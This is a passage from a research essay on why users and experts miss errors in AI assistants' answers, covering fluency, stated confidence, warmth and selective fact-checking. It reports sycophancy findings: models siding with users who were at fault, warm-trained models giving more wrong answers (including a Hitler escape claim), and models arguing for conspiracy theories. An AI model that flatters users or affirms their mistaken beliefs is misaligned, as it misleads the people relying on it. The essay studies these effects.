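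There was no answer key, so these percentages are not values of d, but they do set a limit on it. If all 39 replies that the specialist faulted were wrong, the doctor with four years' experience, who faulted 23, caught at most 59% of them. The specialist may have been stricter as well as better informed, having faulted 17% of the replies written by the centre's own staff, compared with 6% and 7% for the other two doctors. Some of those faults were omissions. The three often disagreed about which replies contained errors, and with only one doctor at each level of experience, nobody can separate the effect of experience from that of temperament.

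Programmers missed many errors even when they could check the answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) graded ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. That figure is now only of historical interest. They then gave 12 people with programming experience, nearly all of them students, 20 minutes to judge a sample of answers. The participants could search most of the web and run the code, but they overlooked the errors in 39% of the wrong answers, so d was about 61%.

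Half of the participants blamed their own lack of expertise for missing errors. But Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in it. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a study with 12 people judging about five questions each was too small to detect a moderate relationship. Seven participants said that logical, easy-to-read explanations had persuaded them, which is a matter of style more than knowledge.

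Professional expertise may also be too broad a category, since a doctor who is an expert compared with most patients may be closer to a novice at judging a mole. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 survey, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions with advice from a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 74% to 87%. When the advice was wrong, only 10% correctly disagreed with it, though those who knew some dermatology did better.

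In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged AI answers about papers they had written themselves, so hardly anyone could be better qualified. The researchers first worked with three experts to sort the errors in 68 answers into a scheme that eventually had 20 patterns in seven categories. Then ten more scientists, recruited at a NASA research centre and with 10 to 45 years of experience, each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers and read the answers aloud, commenting as they went.

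The scientists saw problems that an outsider could not. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the system replied that it modifies light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. The scientist who had asked objected that such a device works by diffraction and that the other three are different processes, though the answer sounds thorough. When asked how diffractive optics are made, the system described their properties and uses. The scientist found that most of this reply was true but that none of it answered the question. Someone who did not know how the devices are made might well have been satisfied with it.

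All ten scientists noticed, without prompting, that the system had misinterpreted one of their papers. Eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed a fabricated citation, by chance, because the system had got the scientist's own name wrong. When the researchers then gave the scientists a checklist of possible errors, eight found invented or garbled citations, according to the paper's table of results, though its text identifies only five of them. Some also found references to pages, sections, tables or figures that did not exist.

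The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the frequency of these errors is weak evidence of how often current assistants make them. The scientists' failure to notice the errors is more likely to recur with newer models. They knew, or could easily have looked up, what their own papers cited, but they were reading for the science and did not think to look at the references.

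### Knowledge that goes unused

A user may miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognise it or because they don't apply the knowledge they have. Let k be the share of errors that a user knows enough to recognise, and p the share of those that the user catches. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the share of all errors that the user detects is d = k·p. A beginner who knows enough to recognise 30% of errors and catches all of those (k = 30%, p = 100%) has a d of 30%. So does a specialist who could recognise 90% but catches only a third of those (k = 90%, p = 33%). Teaching the subject would help the beginner, but the specialist would gain far more from having a reason to check for errors.

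The checklist that Martin-Boyle and colleagues used is an example of such a reason. It taught the scientists nothing about their own papers, so it must have worked mainly by raising p. A plain warning may do something similar. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified samples with AI advice. Afterwards, 93% of those who had been warned said they had detected errors, compared with 82% of those who had not. Participants who said they had detected errors were then asked how many of the recommendations were wrong, and their answers averaged 24% with the warning and 21% without it, too close to count as a real difference. People who expect errors may be more likely to say they saw some, so these figures are weaker evidence than the scientists' citations.

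In a larger experiment, every participant had the knowledge to spot the error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's five-part exercise, a list stating whether each part was right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four parts right, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one with only one part right, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the grade, and asked what grade the work deserved.

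Teachers could find the error just by counting. But when the grade was too harsh, those who believed a colleague had given it chose grades that were, on average, 1.4 points away from the fair one, while those who believed an AI had given it were 1.6 points away. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label (the raw averages differ by about 14%). When the grade was too lenient, the average distances were 1.9 points for the human label and 1.8 for the AI label, and the difference was not significant.

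The 22% is evidence that people defer to AI, but the 1.4 points matter more for explaining missed errors. The harsh grade was 3 points too low, and even when AI wasn't mentioned, the teachers' own grades were on average almost half that far from the fair grade. Most of the failure to correct the harsh grade therefore had nothing to do with AI. The grade of 5 seems to have acted as an anchor, a starting figure from which people adjust too little. Some teachers may also have thought a 5 was defensible, although the effect of the AI label remained when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point.

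It is less clear why the label mattered only for harsh grades. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says of AI, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' ratings only partly support this. The teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader for both harsh and lenient grades, though the difference was smaller for harsh ones. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grades, so they may have been justifying those choices.

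The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but not on their counterparts. This would count against the idea that skilled users are the best supervisors, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences. The checklist also made the task unlike real grading, where teachers have to work out which parts are right and would also miss some errors through lack of knowledge.

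Doctors, too, can fail to use evidence they have seen. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after each decision, so they could have discovered that the classification was worthless. Yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

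In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. An earlier sample of anonymous internet users showed the same pattern on a similar task, though Vinas and colleagues did not test the physicians and internet users side by side.

Medical training gave the physicians no obvious advantage, but it could contribute little because the disease was invented. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the classification may have been sensible at first, since doctors cannot re-test every established guideline on their own patients. But following the classification made it harder to disprove, because a physician who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to learn how people fare without the drug.

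Experts can also defer too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, did not perform better when they saw them. Such distrust would raise f in the formula. An expert who caught 70% of errors but suspected 10% of right answers would judge an assistant with a 10% error rate to be wrong 16% of the time.

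## Second explanation: fluent and friendly answers are believed more

People are more inclined to believe a statement when it is easy to read, even if the ease has nothing to do with its content. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether each was true. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the easily read statements true more often.

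Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and colour is only one source of it. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to accept the proverb "birds of a feather flock together" than "birds of a feather flock conjointly", which means the same but does not rhyme.

Repetition has a larger effect than colour, which shifted judgements by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements they had met before as truer than new ones by a little over a third of a standard deviation, a small effect by the usual conventions, after correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.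 In one experiment that Reber and Unkelbach cite, 71 students judged statements, half of them false, and rated 59% of those they had seen half an hour earlier as true.

Repetition makes a statement more believable even to people who don't remember encountering it, and the effect can persist despite a warning. In a 1992 experiment that Reber and Unkelbach also describe, Begg and colleagues told participants that every statement in a man's voice was true and every statement in a woman's voice was false, or the reverse. Participants later judged the supposedly false statements true more often than statements they had never heard, apparently because the statements still felt familiar after participants had forgotten which ones were labeled false.

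*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* analyses response times and traces the effect to easier reading, faster accumulation of evidence for "true", and a general lean towards answering "true". This lean makes people accept more statements, both true and false, so it raises belief without improving their ability to tell the two apart.

### Knowing better helps only partly

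Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew. For most people, "the Atlantic is the largest ocean" would be such a statement. The results fitted an account in which people first judge a statement by how easy it feels to process, and search their memory only when it does not feel easy.

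*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) casts doubt on that order. It reanalysed seven earlier data sets and found that they fitted the opposite account about as well. In that account, people search their memory first and rely on how easy a statement is to process only if they find nothing. Two new experiments favoured this account. In one, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and wildly implausible falsehoods. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones.

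In the other experiment, participants read a hint before each statement. For the claim that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, for example, a useful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Useful hints made participants much better at telling true statements from false ones, but repetition affected their judgements as much as it did after irrelevant hints.

Knowledge therefore gives partial protection, which may help explain why experts overlook errors that they know enough to recognise. A scientist who would notice a false claim in a clumsy paragraph might miss it in a fluent one.

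### Why ease can be a fair sign of truth

Reber and Unkelbach ask whether people are right to use fluency in this way, and answer with Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true)·P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true)·P(true) + P(fluent | false)·P(false)]

The argument covers only statements a person has met before, and starts from the assumption that meeting a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The fluency terms then cancel, leaving P(true), the share of truths among the statements the person has met. If most of those are true, believing what feels familiar is right more often than tossing a coin.

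In their example, 90% of familiar statements are true, and people accept 60% of familiar statements regardless of whether they are true. People are then right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). They would be right 90% of the time if they accepted every familiar statement, so on these assumptions they rely on fluency too little.

True statements may also be more fluent than false ones. The Great Pyramid's height can be misstated in many ways but has only one correct value, so people should see the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one, unless a specific error has caught on. Reber and Unkelbach concede that there is little direct evidence of how often people encounter true and false statements in daily life, so this part of the argument rests on plausibility.

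If people learn from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true, different experience should change that association. Unkelbach tested this in 2007. Participants first saw statements whose truth was obvious, such as "A day has 24 hours" and "Aluminium is heavier than gold". For one group, the true statements appeared in strong colour contrast and the false ones in weak contrast. For the other group, Unkelbach swapped the contrasts. Both groups then judged obscure statements. The first group more often judged the easy-to-read statements true, as people usually do, while the second more often judged the hard-to-read ones true. The reversal also carried over from colour to repetition, though the effect of repetition has since proved harder to retrain.

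### Smooth answers, right or wrong

People who write about a subject they don't know often give themselves away by being vague or using the wrong terms, so fluent writing is some evidence of knowledge. A language model can write grammatical, well-organised prose on almost any subject, even when its answer is wrong. If its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, fluency doesn't help readers tell them apart. Readers who learned to trust fluency in human writing may still trust it in a model's answers.

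Suppose an assistant answers every question fluently and is right 80% of the time. A reader who knows this accuracy rate starts with odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is right. If the reader also thinks that right answers are twice as likely as wrong ones to be fluent, the odds rise to 8 to 1, and the reader gives each answer an 89% chance of being right. The reader now expects 11% of answers to be wrong instead of 20%, and has nine percentage points of extra confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

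If users missed errors only because they knew too little, polishing an answer's prose without changing its facts would not affect how much they believed it. If fluency matters, polishing should make them doubt wrong answers less (a lower d) and right answers less (a lower f). The lower f can help readers who doubt right answers too often, like the engineering students who rejected a fifth of the correct physics solutions.

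Users would find it hard to stop treating ease of reading as a sign of truth. Unkelbach's participants saw both easy and difficult statements and knew which were true, but an assistant's answers are nearly all easy to read, and users often never find out which were wrong. At most, they could learn that ease of reading doesn't indicate whether an answer is true.

Fluency also has an especially strong effect when it is surprising, as when an easy statement follows several harder ones. A clear AI answer about tax might therefore be more convincing to someone who has just struggled through the tax office's guidance than to someone who reads AI prose all day. This is a guess, because the experiments used single sentences rather than whole answers.

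Assistants also repeat themselves. In one explanation of two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 wrote at least four times in one paragraph that the carts end up with the same velocity. Repetition may also increase trust in the assistant itself, because people find a source more credible when it repeats its statements, according to *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025).

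### Longer and surer explanations

This explanation comes from experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, who tested how readers respond to the length and wording of AI answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions, ranging from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions in a few words each.

The researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs. On the exam questions, they used the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other three. On the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Participants read the model's explanation and then rated each answer without seeing these numbers.

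In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 participants read explanations in nine styles, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure"). The "matched wording" rows below use only the ratings from the second experiment where the stated confidence matched the model's actual confidence.

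| | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error, in points (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers, default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Readers, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination, as AUC (0.5 is chance)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
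| Readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, readers' calibration error exceeded the model's by 16 points for GPT-3.5 and about 14 points for PaLM 2, but by only 2 points for the trivia questions. The gap in discrimination was large for all three models. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the text conveyed little of it to readers. Among readers of GPT-3.5's answers, those who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not reliably better at judging the answers than other readers.

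The researchers' university announced that people "generally overestimate the accuracy" of such models (UC Irvine, 2025). The evidence for this is less secure than the evidence that people are poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, because the researchers deliberately included many questions where the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the experiment's trivia questions correctly, but 85% of the 5,000 questions they were drawn from. A reader who gave every answer an 85% chance of being correct would have been right about the larger set but 22 points too confident in the experiment. However, selection cannot explain the results for PaLM 2, which scored about 50% on both the selected exam questions and the full set.

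Across the three models, participants were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in the briefest replies, which gave only the answer and a level of certainty. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies had about nine. The data were 25 times as probable if confidence differed between long and short explanations as if it did not. But long explanations did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC, which measures this ability and is 0.5 at chance, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies, with moderate evidence that the two did not differ.

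Content as well as style may have contributed to this effect. Longer explanations offer more reasons, which readers may have weighed. The prompts also sometimes changed the content in other ways. On the question about the carts, the right answer was "velocity", but when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a short, unsure explanation of that answer, it ended by saying that "linear momentum" was correct. Readers who lost confidence after seeing this were reacting to the contradiction as well as the hesitant tone.

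Stated confidence also strongly affected participants' trust. For all three models, they believed explanations that said "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Steyvers and colleagues used the participants' ratings to simulate an assistant whose wording reflects its confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations where the model's confidence was 65% or less, "sure" explanations where it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" explanations in between. Participants' calibration error fell from 26 to 15 points, and their discrimination rose from 0.59 to 0.69. On the trivia questions, matched wording left participants better calibrated than the model itself, which was somewhat underconfident.

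These improvements are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure the improvements. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error averaged 20 points and the AUC 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than with default explanations. In another experiment, 81 people read default explanations that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had rewritten to sound either more or less sure, and the gains were similar.

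Knowing better when to doubt the model did not help participants answer the exam questions. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They had little knowledge of their own to draw on, though outside the experiment they might have looked up the answer. Matched wording also makes a model's confident errors more persuasive, because those answers then include phrases like "I am sure".

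Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why default explanations sound surer than they should. Companies train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. A model that has already committed to an answer may also produce whatever text best fits it. The experiments did not test either idea.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are several generations old. The main results held for three models, two kinds of question and two ways of changing the wording, but one research group ran all the tests, and the questions had short answers. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so readers as confident as these participants would overestimate their accuracy less, and might underestimate it. The effects of an answer's length and stated confidence depend more on readers than on models, so they are more likely to persist, though readers have had several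 more years of experience with AI.

### Conversation and warmth

The same words can seem more or less credible depending on their format. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) presented identical text as a Wikipedia article, as simulated ChatGPT output and as simulated speech from Amazon's Alexa. Participants found the text less credible as a Wikipedia article than in either of the other forms. Yet they rated online encyclopedias the most trustworthy of the three kinds of service in general, so a survey of attitudes would have ranked the formats in nearly the opposite order.

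People may have found Wikipedia's format less credible because it made errors easier to spot, rather than because it lacked a conversational tone. Anderl and colleagues point out that readers can spot factual errors more easily on a static page than in speech or in text that streams onto the screen. The result also dates from when ChatGPT was much newer to most people.

Making a model friendlier can also make its answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the AI's replies to be warmer, with more empathy and informality, while trying to keep the content the same. They compared the original and warm versions of each model on questions with verifiable answers.

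The warm versions made more errors on every kind of question. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 for trivia. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages and presumably describes particular models or conditions.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) includes two chatbot answers about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", said that many people believe in the escape, and claimed that declassified American documents supported the idea.

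To check that warmth, not the extra training, was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Depending on the model and the test, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm versions of most models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the problem.

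Companies and users can also make a chatbot warmer by instructing it to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tried this with two models in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), and found smaller, less consistent increases in errors.

When a question included both a mistaken belief and an expression of emotion, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 points higher than the original models', compared with 6.8 points higher on questions with neither. An audit that asks neutral questions could therefore understate how often a warm assistant gives wrong answers to someone who is upset and mistaken. That person's questions would produce more errors than the auditor's, although people usually expect the difference in question mix to have the opposite effect.

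Ibrahim and colleagues counted the models' errors. People rated the warm versions' replies as warmer, but nobody in these tests had to decide whether an answer was true. The results show that a friendly tone can accompany more mistakes, but not whether it makes people believe those mistakes or check them less often.

### When longer answers deserve more belief

Believing a longer or better-explained answer can be reasonable. In ordinary use, an assistant may write more when it has more relevant information, and an explanation gives a knowledgeable reader steps to check. In the warmth experiments, the error rate was about 0.32 points lower for each additional 100 characters in a reply, which is some evidence that longer answers can deserve more trust.

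By that measure, a longer answer justifies slightly more confidence. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5's long explanations were about 80 words, or roughly 500 characters, longer than its short ones, which would correspond to an error rate 1.6 points lower. Readers would have been justified in becoming one or two points more confident on seeing the longer version, but not ten. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions.

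The sensible rule of trusting longer explanations fails in the experiment because Steyvers and colleagues told the model how much to write. Each answer was already fixed, so a longer explanation could not make it more accurate. Reber and Unkelbach make the same complaint about much fluency research, in which experimenters break the link between familiarity and truth and then call people's reliance on familiarity a bias. Such experiments can show that people use a cue, but not that they are wrong to use it in daily life.

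The objection is weaker for the fluency that almost all AI answers share. Good prose may be a useful sign of knowledge in human writing, but if an assistant's replies are all equally well written, readers cannot use it to tell which are better. Readers who believe such an assistant may still be right most of the time, but only because it is usually accurate.

### Separating style from content

Reber and Schwarz, and Anderl and colleagues, kept the words identical and changed only how they looked or sounded. Any difference in belief must come from the presentation, though it may arise because one format makes errors easier to see. Steyvers and colleagues kept the answer the same but let the reasons change along with the length, so their results cannot separate the effect of style from that of argument. Ibrahim and colleagues let the answers change too. That design suits testing whether a tone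 brings more errors, but it cannot show how readers respond.

Researchers could run a cleaner test by writing a plain and a polished version of each answer in a set of right and wrong AI answers. An editor would check that both versions contain the same claims and reasons. Each reader would see one version of each answer and estimate the chance that it is right. If polish raised confidence equally in right and wrong answers, it would make people more trusting without changing how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. If it raised confidence mainly in wrong answers, it would make errors harder to spot.

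Even that test would not show how much readers should trust polished answers. Researchers would also need to grade answers that assistants give in ordinary use and check whether the polished or longer ones are right more often. Readers rely too much on polish or length only if their confidence rises with it by more than accuracy does.

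## Third explanation: users check few answers, and not a fair sample

A user's impression of an assistant depends heavily on which of its answers they have seen turn out right or wrong, and they have usually seen only a few. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and many users each check ten randomly chosen answers. About 35% of them will find no errors (0.9¹⁰), and about 26% will find two or more. Even though everyone checked carefully, the first group has reason to think the assistant almost never fails, and the second that it fails at least 20% of the time.

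Users check few answers, and they don't choose them at random. If they did, the users who were too trusting would roughly balance those who were too wary. The errors a user learns about depend on four things: which questions they ask and how they phrase them, which answers they check, which results they notice, and whether they keep using the assistant.

### Questions that invite agreement

People learn not to ask an assistant about things it does badly. Someone who gets a wrong bus time may stop asking about buses, and then they get wrong answers less often even though the assistant hasn't improved. Their impression may still be accurate for the questions they keep asking, so this habit doesn't necessarily lead them to misjudge the assistant.

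The phrasing of questions is more of a problem. If a question contains a mistaken belief and the assistant goes along with it, the error looks like confirmation, and people rarely investigate those errors. Psychologists use the term selective exposure for the tendency to seek, and leave unchallenged, information that agrees with what one already believes. It affects web search too. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elsweiler and others, on how people use search to verify news, as evidence that users favour results that fit their beliefs. But a search page also shows competing results, while an assistant usually gives a single answer.

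Assistants often agree with users when they shouldn't, at least about personal matters. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was. The models, tested between March and August 2025, told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

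Cheng and colleagues then tested how agreement affects trust. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Using hidden instructions, they had the model treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the agreeing version rated it 8% higher on a scale of dependability and competence, and said they were 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. In a separate experiment, 804 people read a single reply to an imaginary dispute, and the differences were 6% and 13%.

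Those percentages don't measure how much trust agreement adds, because the other version was not neutral. It had instructions to find the user's conduct unreasonable, so part of the difference may come from participants rating a critic lower. The effect is also modest, under half a point on a scale from 0 to 7. It seems more telling that participants described the agreeing model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, so they apparently did not discount its praise.

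*Sycophantic AI* concerns disputes that have no answer key, while *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) deals with claims of fact. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued either for it or against it. Those who heard the case for the theory reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. Selective exposure doesn't obviously explain this difference, because the participants began undecided, though they had picked the theory themselves and may have partly wanted it to be true.

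### Checking the answers that look odd

Suppose a user has asked 200 questions and received 20 wrong answers. The user checks only the 20 answers that seem odd, and 4 of those are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked odd, so the user checked | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Looked fine, so the user did not check | 16 | 164 | 180 |
| All answers | 20 | 180 | 200 |

A user who asks 200 questions might check only the 20 answers that look odd and find four mistakes. If 16 of the 180 unchecked answers are also wrong, the true error rate is 10%. A user who divides the four mistakes by all 200 answers will put the error rate at 2%, which assumes that every unchecked answer was right. One who divides by the 20 checked answers will put it at 20%, which assumes that the answers that looked fine were wrong as often as the odd ones, although only 9% of them were. So the same habit of checking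 can leave one person too trusting and another too suspicious. It isn't known which is more common.

The user who arrives at 2% has a less accurate impression after checking than before. Before looking anything up, this user doubted 20 of 200 answers, a felt error rate of 10%. That matched the actual error rate by luck, because the user suspected 16 right answers and missed 16 errors. Looking up the suspicious answers cleared the 16 right ones but left the 16 missed errors undetected. In the formula from the first explanation, F = U·d + (1 − U)·f, the checks cut f to zero and left d at 20%, so F fell to 2%. This will happen to anyone who looks up only suspicious answers and then counts the errors they know about, because such checks remove false alarms but can't find errors the user never suspected.

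Users can correct for this by also checking some answers that seem fine. If the user checked 20 of the other 180, chosen at random, they would find about two errors. That rate suggests 18 errors in the 180, and adding the 4 known errors gives 22 in 200, or 11%. With so few checks, the estimate could easily come out at 7% or 16%, but it isn't biased in either direction.

### When it is reasonable not to check

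Hardly anyone would do that for its own sake, and often they would be right not to. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. Assuming that a check always catches an error, it is worth making when

p·L > c

Suppose a check takes three minutes and the probability p that an answer is wrong is 10%. If a wrong answer would waste 20 minutes, skipping the check loses two minutes on average, so the user should skip it. If a wrong answer would waste an hour, skipping the check loses six minutes on average, so the user should check. When a check catches only a share s of errors, it saves p·s·L on average, where L is the time a wrong answer would waste, so a poor check is worth making less often.

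Double-checking AI answers can use up the hours that AI saves, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. The article also cites March 2026 research on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. For a worker in that position, L is close to zero however much the mistake hurts the customer, so not checking is sensible for the worker even though it is bad for everyone downstream.

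To apply the rule, the user has to estimate p from the same skewed record. In the case where an error wastes an hour, suppose the user believes p is 2% when it is really 10%. The expected loss seems to be 1.2 minutes, less than the three minutes a check takes, so the user doesn't check. The expected loss is really six minutes, so the check would have been worth making. A user who underestimates the error rate therefore skips the checks that would correct the estimate.

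By contrast, a user who overestimates p, believing it is 20%, keeps checking, finds that about one answer in ten is wrong, and has reason to trust the assistant more. Among people who keep using an assistant, excessive trust should therefore tend to last longer than excessive distrust. However, users notice some errors without checking, as when code crashes, and people who distrust an assistant so much that they stop using it learn no more than people who never check.

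The rule also undervalues early checks, because it counts only the benefit to the answer being checked. For someone about to ask an assistant several hundred questions, the first few checks also give a better estimate of p to use for the rest. Twenty random checks at three minutes each take an hour. That hour may be worthwhile for a person who plans to rely on the assistant at work, even if none of the checks passes the test on its own.

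Axios raises the possibility that people will stop fact-checking altogether once AI is accurate enough. That could be the right decision even if it leaves them with more uncaught errors than before. In the figures above, an error wastes an hour and a check takes three minutes, so checking saves time on average only when p is above 5%. With p at 10%, a well-informed user spends 600 minutes checking all 200 answers and acts on no errors. If a better model lowers p to 4%, the same user stops checking and loses 480 minutes to 8 uncaught errors. The user is two hours better off than before but has no new evidence about the error rate.

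### Who checks

The worked example assumes that people check an answer because it looks odd. Yazan and colleagues tested this and found that whether someone checks depends more on the person than on the answer.

In one study, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 displayed its answer beside each question. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, randomly arranged. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. This tracking improves on earlier research, which relied on people's own reports of whether they checked.

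Most participants visited websites other than AI tools either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). The other 54 did so for only some questions. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. They were somewhat more likely to consult these websites when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot, but trust in chatbots was a much stronger predictor, and participants who trusted chatbots checked far less.

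Participants described their own behaviour differently. When Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong, and only 33 said they always checked. More than twice as many people checked every answer as said they did, and many who thought of themselves as selective probably weren't.

If checking has nothing to do with whether an answer is wrong, the people who check get a roughly fair sample of the assistant's errors. The unfairness comes instead from the large group of people who don't check, most of whom already trust the assistant. This follows from the cost-of-checking rule for users who start with a low value of p.

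Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude that participants brought with them, but they measured it after the six questions. Participants who checked had a chance to catch the chatbot in three errors, and may have trusted it less as a result. If so, the link between trust and checking arose at least partly because checking lowered trust, not because trust deterred checking. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but both are compatible with the claim that people who don't check stay more trusting.

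The setting may also have made checking look more like a fixed habit than it is. All six questions were obscure, so probably few answers seemed odd to anyone, and the search button encouraged checking throughout. People's checking presumably varies more over a normal week, when the same person asks about a recipe and a tax deadline. Participants also had to be willing to install software that tracked their browsing, and most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned this.

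Checking did not reliably help either. Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, partly because the researchers had picked questions on which web sources conflict and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. But the result also fits a broader finding they cite from Aslett and colleagues (2024). In five experiments, searching online to evaluate a false or misleading news article made people 18–22% more likely to rate it as true. A bad check can do more harm than not checking, because the person still believes the error and now thinks they have confirmed it.

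Half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm style, which opened its replies with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The claims and links were meant to be the same in both styles. Warmth did not change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The safer conclusion is that a warm style makes people agree more in general. The warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this.

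### Errors that pass unnoticed

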